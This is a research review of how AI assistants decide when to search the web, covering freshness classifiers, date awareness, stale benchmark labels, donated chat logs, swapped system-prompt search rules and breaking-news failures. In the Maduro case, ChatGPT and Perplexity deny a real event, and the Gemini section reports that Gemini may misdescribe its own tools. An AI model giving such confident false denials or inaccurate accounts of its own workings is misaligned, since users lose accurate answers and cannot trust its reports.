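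Twelve models were given ten worked examples and asked for a yes or no on each test question. On a scale where random answers score 0.64 and perfect ones 1, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.88, GPT-4.1 0.81 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.67. A small classifier trained on the other questions scored 0.91. A developer could run such a classifier before the main model, so the decision doesn't depend on how well the main model follows a rule.

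The classifier wrongly marked as changeable a question about how many species of elephant "currently" live on the planet, and another about the area of Liechtenstein. It also wrongly marked as evergreen a question about the most popular social network in the world. An assistant that relied on it would search needlessly when asked about elephant species. Whether language models make the same mistake with the word "currently" is largely untested, since Pathirage and Srijomkwan had only one familiar question with a cue. A fair test would need many such questions, including some where "current" means electric current.

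A classifier can't make some of these judgements reliably from memory. An actor's list of films is fixed once the actor is dead, so classifying a question about it depends on whether the actor is still alive. One older question set asks where Karin Stoltenberg's husband works and gives the answer as the United Nations, but he has since died. If a model's training data describes him as alive and employed, the model has no basis for flagging the question as out of date.

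How often an answer changes can also depend on circumstances. For example, the number of seats a party holds in parliament is stable for years, then changes by the minute on election night. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and by whether that rate depends on context. The context-dependent questions were significantly harder for models, especially those with faster-changing answers.

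People may not expect medical knowledge to change, and a rule that tells a model to search for prices, sports results and office-holders would not cover medical questions. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5 gave outdated answers to 15% of the questions, about half of those it failed to answer correctly. GPT-4o gave outdated answers to only 8%, but it also said it did not know the answer to 37%.

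#### Changeable and unknown are different things

Pletenev and colleagues also put 400 questions to GPT-4o through its public website and recorded when it searched. Its searches correlated at 0.66 and 0.77 with the two measures of changeability, the linguists' labels and the classifier's predictions, and at no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty. This suggests that GPT-4o mostly searched when a question was about something that changes. But the uncertainty measures came from open models, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o's own uncertainty also affected when it searched.

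A model that searched only for changeable facts would not look up obscure facts that never change. On six older question sets, the classifier's score ranked a question that Llama-3.1-8B got right above one it got wrong 47% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Deciding well when to search therefore requires estimating both whether the model ever knew the answer and whether the answer has changed, as in the staleness calculation for p_m.

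### Today's date and the cutoff

Without help, a model tends to treat today's date and its own cutoff as the same. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this by asking models what year it was and by having them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats the year as past, and one that continues with "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. The model's implied "now" is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past form.

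In 13 models without chat training, the implied year was on average 10 months from the end of the training data. Chat training then taught models to name a year close to their cutoff when asked. An assistant that assumes it is 2024 when answering a question in late 2026 has little reason to think that anything has changed.

#### What stating the date changes

Many developers put the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the prompt "The current year is [year]" with 351 different years. A small model whose training had included such prompts named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Larger models varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both always named the stated year, but their tenses matched it for 53% and 1% of the years, respectively. Gemma3-27B named the stated year only 30% of the time.

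This was a harsher test than most assistants face, because the years ran from 1900 to 2250 and an assistant usually needs to adjust its sense of the present by only a year or two. The study gives reason to suspect that a model can repeat today's date correctly and still treat last spring's events as the future, but it did not measure how this affects searching.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may have done something like this in the test by Pathirage and Srijomkwan. The code recorded 79 news questions on which Haiku searched and then abstained, and in 31 of them the reason Haiku gave referred to a "future" or "fictional" date. The articles were from November 2025, the model was from 2024, and the prompt did not state the date. But the design of the test may have caused the abstentions. Haiku's replies were limited to 100 tokens, and a second call turned the first reply into a choice of option, so the search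 results may never have reached the final answer. Repeating the test with the date in the prompt would take little effort.

Knowing the date should help a model interpret "last year" or put the right year in a query. The date doesn't show where the model's training data ends, so the prompt should also state the cutoff, as Anthropic's does. However, *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated events and found that the cutoffs stated by vendors and by the models themselves can differ from the measured ones by months or even years. A single model can also have several partial cutoffs, because different stages of training add different facts. Smaller models were less likely to decline questions about later events, so a wrong cutoff may do more harm in those models.

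A model's training cutoff and the current date show how old its information is, but not which facts have changed since the cutoff. If the gap is 14 months, the model still has to estimate whether a mayor, a tax rate or the height of a mountain is likely to have changed in that time.

### Old assumptions in the query

A model that decides to search must write its query from memory. Stojanovska and colleagues measured how search affects accuracy on questions about books, Nobel Prize winners, economic growth and consumer products. Without tools, average accuracy was 0.53 on facts from before the models' cutoffs and 0.01 on later ones. Direct access to web search almost eliminated this gap, with a single model scoring 0.77 on the earlier facts and 0.75 on the later ones. Models that had to delegate to copies of themselves scored 0.66 on the later facts.

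The score was lower partly because models added details to the questions they passed on. GPT-5 often specified whether a title was a book, a film or a song. When it had to delegate and added this detail, it was right for 93% of the older books but only 6% of the books from 2026. For example, *The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 decided to look the title up, but it relied on its memory and asked its copy for the release year of a Lord Huron song with the same title. The copy correctly replied 2015.

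A model with direct access to search made this mistake less often. With that access, 63% of the details GPT-5 added about the 2026 books were right, and it could use the search results to identify the wrong ones.

Models can put old years in a query in the same way. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was looking for the release year of *Desertion*, its second query was "'Desertion' book film movie 2024 2023 2022 2021". The question set included books from 2026, and listing only years up to 2024 steers a search engine away from them. Hu and colleagues give a wrong date in the query as their example of a failure before retrieval. Neither study counts such queries separately, so it is unclear how often this happens.

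Leaving the year out of a search query can be just as bad. In one test, Kale asked the model who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. The model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later head. Telling the model to look for the latest information could make this error more common, since the user wanted an old fact.

#### Choosing between old and new pages

Even a good query returns pages from different years. Kale had annotators classify wrong answers that followed a search and found that a poor query or a poor source caused more than four fifths of the errors about recent changes. Misreading a good page was rare. In one case, a model was asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, found a list of host cities that included Paris, and answered Tokyo.

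Hu and colleagues reached a different conclusion with harder questions and newer models. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro most often went wrong after finding the pages they needed, because other pages misled them. The two results are compatible because many of Kale's questions need one well-chosen search, while Hu and colleagues' questions often require a model to combine several pages, which leaves more room for error after the search.

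In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues gave models fixed sets of pages so that the search engine could not affect the results. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly from the right pages alone, and 64.6% when outdated pages were mixed in. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when the mixture also contained pages that answered a slightly different question, many of them newer than the right page. For a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards, such a page might name Taylor Swift, who holds the record among artists but not among all winners, including engineers. Telling the model to trust the newest page would make this error more likely.

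The models relied heavily on dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

### Why old question sets teach the wrong lesson

Training could in principle teach a model which facts go stale, but training on the usual questions teaches it to treat changeable facts as fixed. The classifier by Pletenev and colleagues marked 18% of a sample of Google users' questions as changeable, along with 17% of MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, 12% of SQuAD, which Labruna and colleagues used for training, and 6% of TriviaQA. Some of the answers given for these changeable questions are still right, but others are long out of date.

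One of the Google questions asks who India's current environment minister is. The answer key lists Harsh Vardhan, but by 2025 the minister was Bhupender Yadav. The table shows how a program using the old key would grade a model in 2025.

| What the model does | Answer | Grade | Correct in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the older name | Harsh Vardhan | Right | No |
| Recalls the newer name | Bhupender Yadav | Wrong | Yes |
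| Searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia | Harsh Vardhan | Right | No |
| Searches the live web | Bhupender Yadav | Wrong | Yes |

If the model gives the older name in all ten attempts, its solve rate is 1.0 and the question gets the label "known". Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer it without searching. If the model has learned the newer name instead, its solve rate is zero and the label is "unknown", so fine-tuning teaches it to search the old copy and replace a correct name with an outdated one.

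An outcome reward has the same problem. A model that knows the older name gains nothing by searching the old copy, and if it searches the live web and finds the current name, it loses reward because the expected answer is outdated. AdaSearch and similar methods can therefore teach a model much about which facts it never learned, but almost nothing about which facts are out of date.

Pletenev and colleagues recommend removing questions whose answers can change, to make testing fairer. Removing them from the training data would also remove the incorrect labels, but the model would then train only on facts that stay the same. It would still have no examples of answers that it knows well but should check anyway.

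### Training on dated questions

The closest published attempt to train a search agent on dated questions comes from law, where the right answer depends on which version of a statute was in force. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) presents LegalSearch-R1, an agent trained on such questions by reinforcement learning. It was rewarded only for the outcome, and nobody labelled good queries. Over 112 training steps, the number of queries that mentioned a date rose from about 100 to more than 250.

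In the final tests, LegalSearch-R1 wrote 502 dated queries on the kinds of question it had trained on and 537 on other kinds. Other agents built on the same model, with the same system prompt, wrote between 97 and 227. Their answers tended to reflect the law as it stood around their training cutoff. The paper reports that training improved consistency with the relevant date by 58% to 80%.

This is good evidence that training can fix a missing or wrong year in a query, and that a shared prompt was not enough to do so. It is weaker evidence about the decision to search, because the agents were built to search and a legal question tied to a date signals the need to search much more clearly than a question about what a permit costs.

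*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) fine-tunes models on critiques of answers that used information from after a stated cutoff, so that they learn to check whether a fact falls before or after a date. This is meant to keep later knowledge out of an answer, for instance when testing forecasts on past events. A model could in principle use the same check to decide to search when a question concerns something after its own cutoff, but the method does not train that step.

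A training set for the general decision of whether to search would need several things that the usual sets lack. Each question needs a date and an answer that was right on that date. The model's unaided attempts need to be graded against that answer, so that confident but outdated replies count as failures. The prompt should state the date, and the search tool has to return pages from the same period, using either an archive for each date or the live web with a frequently updated answer key. Cue words should be equally common in questions that need a search and in those that don't. Otherwise the model will learn to respond to the cue words rather than to whether a search is needed, as GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast seem to have done in part.

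Training questions also can't cover facts that change after the training. Suppose a model's knowledge ends in June, its developer trains it in October to decide when to search, and people use it until the following October. The questions can cover only the first four months of changes, which would include many changed prices but few new mayors, and the model's knowledge will be 16 months old by the end. The developer could state later dates in some training prompts, but because nobody knows the right answers for those dates yet, the labels would have to be based on how often each kind of fact usually changes, as in Zhang and Choi's prediction of how long a fact will last.

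## Observation of assistants in public use

Most of the experiments so far used questions researchers had chosen and models they could control. People ask ChatGPT or Claude for gift ideas, help with code or tomorrow's weather, and the answers depend on the company's trained model, hidden instructions and search engine together. Outsiders can observe the answers, but they can rarely change one part at a time to find out what caused them.

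### Four assistants in everyday use

Amani and colleagues recruited their 613 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. European law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so the participants requested their chat histories from the companies and donated them. The collection contains 171,264 conversations. The table's last column is calculated from the reply counts.

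| Assistant | Users | Conversations | Replies | Replies that used web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 143,730 | 690,754 | 6.1% |
| Claude | 102 | 9,267 | 64,354 | 2.6% |
| Grok | 100 | 9,005 | 53,840 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek | 101 | 9,262 | 36,020 | 4.8% |

These shares cover the whole period of the donated chats, so they understate recent use. Search rates were among the highest for travel, weather, shopping and events, and among the lowest for programming, mathematics and language. ChatGPT searched much less often on health prompts than on travel prompts, although medical advice also changes over time. Models that reason at length before answering searched more than other models from the same company.

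Claude's low share may be due to what its users ask rather than to its decisions. Programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow were prominent among the pages its searches returned, which suggests that many of its users ask about code.

### The same prompts for four models

To compare the models on equal terms, Amani and colleagues took 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT chats, half of which had led ChatGPT to search. They sent these messages to one model from each company through its developer interface, with search optional. They then repeated the prompts on which a model had searched, with search turned off. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored each answer from 1 to 5.

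| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality: search on / off | Completeness: search on / off | Relevance: search on / off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 / 2.81 | 3.52 / 2.56 | 4.06 / 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 / 2.50 | 3.50 / 2.91 | 3.74 / 3.48 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 / 3.30 | 4.13 / 3.57 | 4.24 / 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 / 3.41 | 3.47 / 3.30 | 3.72 / 3.85 |

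Claude had the lowest share of searches in the donated chats and the highest here, so raw usage figures are a poor guide to how readily a model searches.

In a replay of 500 prompts from donated chats on which ChatGPT had originally searched, GPT-5.3-chat skipped the search on at least 360. The chats came from many ChatGPT models, and some users may have turned search on by hand. The same model may also behave differently in the app, so the replay doesn't measure how often the apps search.

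The models mostly agreed on the clearest cases. The counts of search results imply that all four searched on 129 prompts, or 92% of those on which GPT-5.3-chat searched. If the models had chosen independently, the other three would all have searched on only about 37% of those prompts. The models therefore differed mainly in how many less obvious prompts they searched on.

### Whether the searches helped

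Searching raised factuality by 0.5 to 0.7 points in three of the models. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it lowered factuality by 0.12 points and relevance by 0.13, but raised completeness by 0.17. All three changes in Claude's scores were statistically significant.

Frequent searching does not fully explain Claude's result. Claude searched on 83% of prompts, which will include many where searching has little to add, but Grok searched on 77% and still gained 0.51 points. The two models also retrieved a similar number of pages per prompt (21 for Claude and 22 for Grok), so the difference may come from which pages they found or how they used them.

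The next table combines the prompts on which each model searched with those on which it did not. The two averages are calculated from Amani and colleagues' figures.

| Model | Average factuality, model chooses | Average factuality, no search | Search queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 3.90 | 3.81 | 279 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 3.43 | 3.06 | 1,657 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.95 | 3.56 | 2,885 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.48 | 3.58 | 2,000 |

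GPT-5.3-chat almost matched Grok with a tenth of the queries, mainly because its answers from memory were better. It might have scored higher with more searches, but the replay can't show this because Amani and colleagues never made a model search on a prompt where it hadn't already done so.

This gap also weakens one of their conclusions. They infer that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, because answers scored higher when the model chose not to. But the prompts where it didn't search may have been easier. Some were probably creative requests, for which the judge had instructions to treat internal consistency as factuality. The replay can therefore detect searches that didn't help, but not cases where a model should have searched but didn't.

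The scores are also unreliable for individual answers. On a sample of 30 prompts, the judge's factuality score was within one point of the median human score 67% of the time, while two people picking scores at random would be that close 52% of the time. The three human raters barely agreed with one another on factuality, scoring 0.005 on a chance-corrected measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts, but a consistent bias does not. For example, Amani and colleagues do not report giving this judge a search tool, and a judge without one might mark a correct recent fact as wrong. Such a bias could more easily explain Claude's loss of 0.12 points than the other models' much larger gains.

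Searching also doesn't stop a model from using its memory. Amani and colleagues found that at least 15% to 20% of the individual claims in answers that used search had no support in any page the model had cited or retrieved. In the donated ChatGPT answers, these unsupported claims averaged 2.84 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation beside them.

### Swapping the search rules

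Amani and colleagues gave each of three OpenAI models the search rules of the other two and counted its searches on the same 1,000 prompts. This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of trained tendencies against written rules in commercial assistants.

| Rules written for | Searches by o4-mini | Searches by GPT-4.1-mini | Searches by GPT-5.3-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 478 | 407 | 140 |
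| GPT-4.1-mini | 640 | 417 | 145 |
| o4-mini | 634 | 440 | 169 |

With each model under its own rules, o4-mini made 494 more searches than GPT-5.3-chat. Giving o4-mini the rules of GPT-5.3-chat cut its searches by 156, about a third of that difference. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the rules of o4-mini added only 29, or 6% of the difference. Averaged over the whole table, changing the model moved the count from 151 to 584, while changing the rules moved it from 342 to 414.

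The small rise in GPT-5.3-chat is surprising given the rules it received, which were those for o4-mini. They require a search whenever the model is "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is current and complete, and end with an instruction to "err on the side of over-browsing". GPT-5.3-chat still answered 831 of the 1,000 prompts without searching, which suggests that a model's trained tendency can outweigh even an emphatic rule.

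The experiment doesn't prove that this holds in general. The rules are reverse-engineered copies that Amani and colleagues rearranged under common headings, so the wording may differ from OpenAI's. They also supplied the borrowed rules separately from the model's own system prompt, so a model may have had to follow two sets at once.

All three sets of rules also require a search for time-sensitive, obscure and high-stakes questions, so a model that follows them closely should behave similarly under all three. A stronger test would include a run with no search rule and runs with opposite rules, such as "search for every question" and "search only if the user asks". Rules can have much larger effects in other models. In the tests of prompt wording, one clause about the answer format almost stopped Qwen2.5-72B from using its tools.

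The three models also come from one company, OpenAI, which may have trained them with prompts like these. If so, part of their trained tendency could be a rule they learned from earlier prompts. Models from other companies may give more weight to a developer's instructions.

Amani and colleagues counted the searches in the swap but did not score the answers, so it is unclear whether the 156 searches that o4-mini dropped were useful. A rule that barely changed the total number of searches could still have improved decisions about when to search, if it replaced needless searches with useful ones.

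### What the companies' rules contain

OpenAI's three sets of rules differ more in detail than in purpose. The rules for o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, require a search for any question that could benefit from recent or niche information. They cover one-word requests such as "Apple", because the company might be in the news. The shorter set for GPT-4.1-mini includes a rule to search whenever the model would otherwise refuse because its knowledge might be out of date.

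The rules for GPT-5.3-chat, released in March 2026, list nine reasons to search, including checking a fact at the user's request, finding a source and advising on an expensive purchase. They also list cases where the model should not search, such as greetings, translations of text the user supplied and creative writing that needs no references. The o4-mini rules have no such list.

Some of these rules, such as searching when "remotely uncertain", rely on a judgement that models make badly. Others avoid this problem by specifying which kinds of facts require a search. GPT-5.3-chat must search for the holders of government offices, regardless of its confidence. The o4-mini rules include a request to draw the current president, which is not phrased as a request for information but still requires knowing who holds the office.

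#### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic publishes its core prompt only for some chats with web search turned off, so the public text mostly contains rules about warning and abstaining. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 gives a knowledge cutoff at the end of January 2026. When asked, for example, who currently holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and direct the user to web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims it cannot check about events after the cutoff.

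The September 2026 prompt for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 keeps these rules and moves the cutoff to the end of June. It adds that Claude should admit when it cannot verify a name, figure or web address, and say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer. These additions apply to both old and new facts, so they address gaps in the model's knowledge as well as outdated knowledge.

In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5.1 about the parts of its system prompt that Anthropic does not publish. The reply described a core prompt followed by separate blocks for individual features, including guidelines for web search and citations. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that chats with search turned on use other versions of the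 prompt.

Developers can also put a missing fact directly into the prompt. The prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state who was president of the United States. Willison reports that Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026.

Willison (2026) quotes a longer notice from the prompt for Claude Opus 5. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, which Opus 5 could not have learned about in training. The notice supplies the facts and adds that Claude should check for newer information when it can search. Such notices work well for a few predictable questions, but someone at the company has to spot each gap and write the text.

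The search rules have also become more permissive. Breunig (2025) compared the prompts of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that Claude 3.7 was told to search only with the user's approval, while Claude 4 was encouraged to search straight away if necessary. Breunig guesses that Anthropic was responding to people increasingly using Claude as a search engine. He also considers greater confidence in the model's searching as an explanation.

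#### Documentation and marketing

In Google's documentation for developers, as in Anthropic's, search is a tool that they add to a request.

Google has also offered developers a way to decide outside the model whether to search, according to *How Google Decides When to Use Gemini Grounding for User Queries*, an article by the search-marketing firm Dejan. The system, called dynamic retrieval, predicts how much a question would benefit from a search and compares that score with a threshold the developer can set. Raising the threshold reduces searches without rewriting a prompt or retraining a model, but a poor prediction can still lead to the wrong decision.

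Companies tell ordinary users less. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, collected some of their promises in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". Perplexity, an AI search service, promises content from the web "in real time". Users can't tell from these promises how much of the choice to search comes from training, a written rule or separate software.

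### Current knowledge cutoffs

How often an assistant needs to search depends partly on how old its knowledge is. The table lists recent knowledge cutoffs and the time that had passed since each by early December 2026. The date for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic. The other dates are less certain and come from Temso, a company whose software tracks how AI models describe brands.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Months since |
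|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | June 2026 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | May 2026 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 8 |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | January 2026 | 10 |

Knowledge cutoffs have moved forward quickly. Around the middle of 2026, the consumer technology magazine Stuff reported a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the end of January 2026 for Claude. New models therefore have more recent knowledge than older ones, but it is still several months out of date when they are released.

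A five-month gap between cutoffs is enough to affect accuracy. For an office that changes hands about every four years, the earlier calculation gives a model with a June cutoff an 88% chance of naming the current holder, and one with a January cutoff an 80% chance. Under the same assumptions, a search is worthwhile when that chance is below 90%, so every model in the table should look up such an office.

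A single date also hides differences between subjects. One reason, which the research institute Ai2 describes in work with its Olmo models, is that even a recent copy of the web contains many old pages, so a model can treat outdated information on some subjects as current.

### A breaking news story

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, *Wired* journalists asked four assistants why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured him. The assistants were the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the event and suggested that the user had encountered misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking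 news* points out that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

*Wired* described such errors as expected, because the ChatGPT model it tested had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. The Tow Center's researchers disagreed. They gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. Because OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, they concluded that the error came from inconsistent decisions about when to search. Some Slashdot commenters reported correct answers from ChatGPT and other assistants on the afternoon of the capture.

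The Tow Center's explanation is more convincing because an old cutoff can't explain why the same assistant later answered correctly. But the two tests don't isolate the model's decision. By 5 January there were far more news reports to find, and OpenAI could have changed the system prompt or other software in the meantime. Chance could also have played a part, because a model can make different choices given the same prompt. Repeating the question 20 times on the first morning would have helped to separate these explanations.

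Perplexity's mistake had a different explanation. A spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", according to CJR. According to the Tow Center, the system then devoted less computing power to the question, which could have led to an answer from old data. If so, the decisive error came from software that sorts questions before they are answered. Training the model to decide better when to search, or improving the search rule in its prompt, would not have fixed that error.

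The user's question contained no word such as "today" or "latest" to signal a recent event. The user assumed the event had happened and asked why, which made it easy for a model with old information to treat the premise as false. A rule like the one in Anthropic's current prompts, not to confirm or deny events after its training cutoff without checking, would have produced a less harmful answer even without a search.

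*Wired* and the Tow Center also disagree about who is responsible for outdated answers. *Wired* advises users to remember that these assistants are likely to be out of date. The Tow Center argues in *CJR* that this asks users to anticipate decisions they cannot see, and that failing to search on a plain question about current events is a product defect when the company advertises up-to-date answers.

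Like case reports in medicine, these reports can establish that a failure happens and sometimes suggest a cause worth testing. They can't show how common the failure is, because people publish striking errors and rarely publish the ordinary questions that an assistant answered correctly. They are most useful when they include the exact wording, the time, the version of the assistant and whether it searched. *Wired* and the Tow Center recorded enough of this for others to compare the two tests.

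### Gemini and its search tool

Some users believe that Google withholds the search tool from Gemini on certain questions. The AI Downside's *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web — and Won't Tell You It Didn't* (2026) claims that Google's software classifies each question before the model receives it, then either leaves out the search tool or adds an instruction not to use it.

The article's best evidence is a test that a user described on Reddit. Gemini searched when the user asked for the weather in English, but not when the user asked with the single Finnish word "sää". In the Finnish case, Gemini wrote in its visible reasoning that it had no search tool. The article also relies on complaints in Google's help forum and on a leaked system prompt with an instruction not to search. In *Issue with Gemini's web search engine or web search*, a post on Google's developer forum, another user blames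 a classifier that blocks searches to save resources.

Google's pages support only part of this. *View related sources from Gemini Apps* confirms that some answers come without sources or links, which is consistent with answering from memory but doesn't prove it. The developer documentation shows that Gemini can run with or without a search tool, and with dynamic retrieval, Google has used a separate system to decide when to search. These examples come from developer products, so they don't establish what happens in the Gemini app.

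Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it provides fresh information. This weakens some of the evidence, because Gemini may be wrong when it says it lacks a search tool or repeats an instruction it claims to have received.

The weather test is also inconclusive. The AI Downside treats the difference between languages as a sign that software decided whether to search before the model started. But the difference could also have come from the model, which received one Finnish word instead of an English request. It is plausible that Gemini sometimes fails to search when it should, given how many users describe this. Whether Google removes the search tool on those occasions is unconfirmed, and outsiders would need Google's records of which tools the model had for each question to check.
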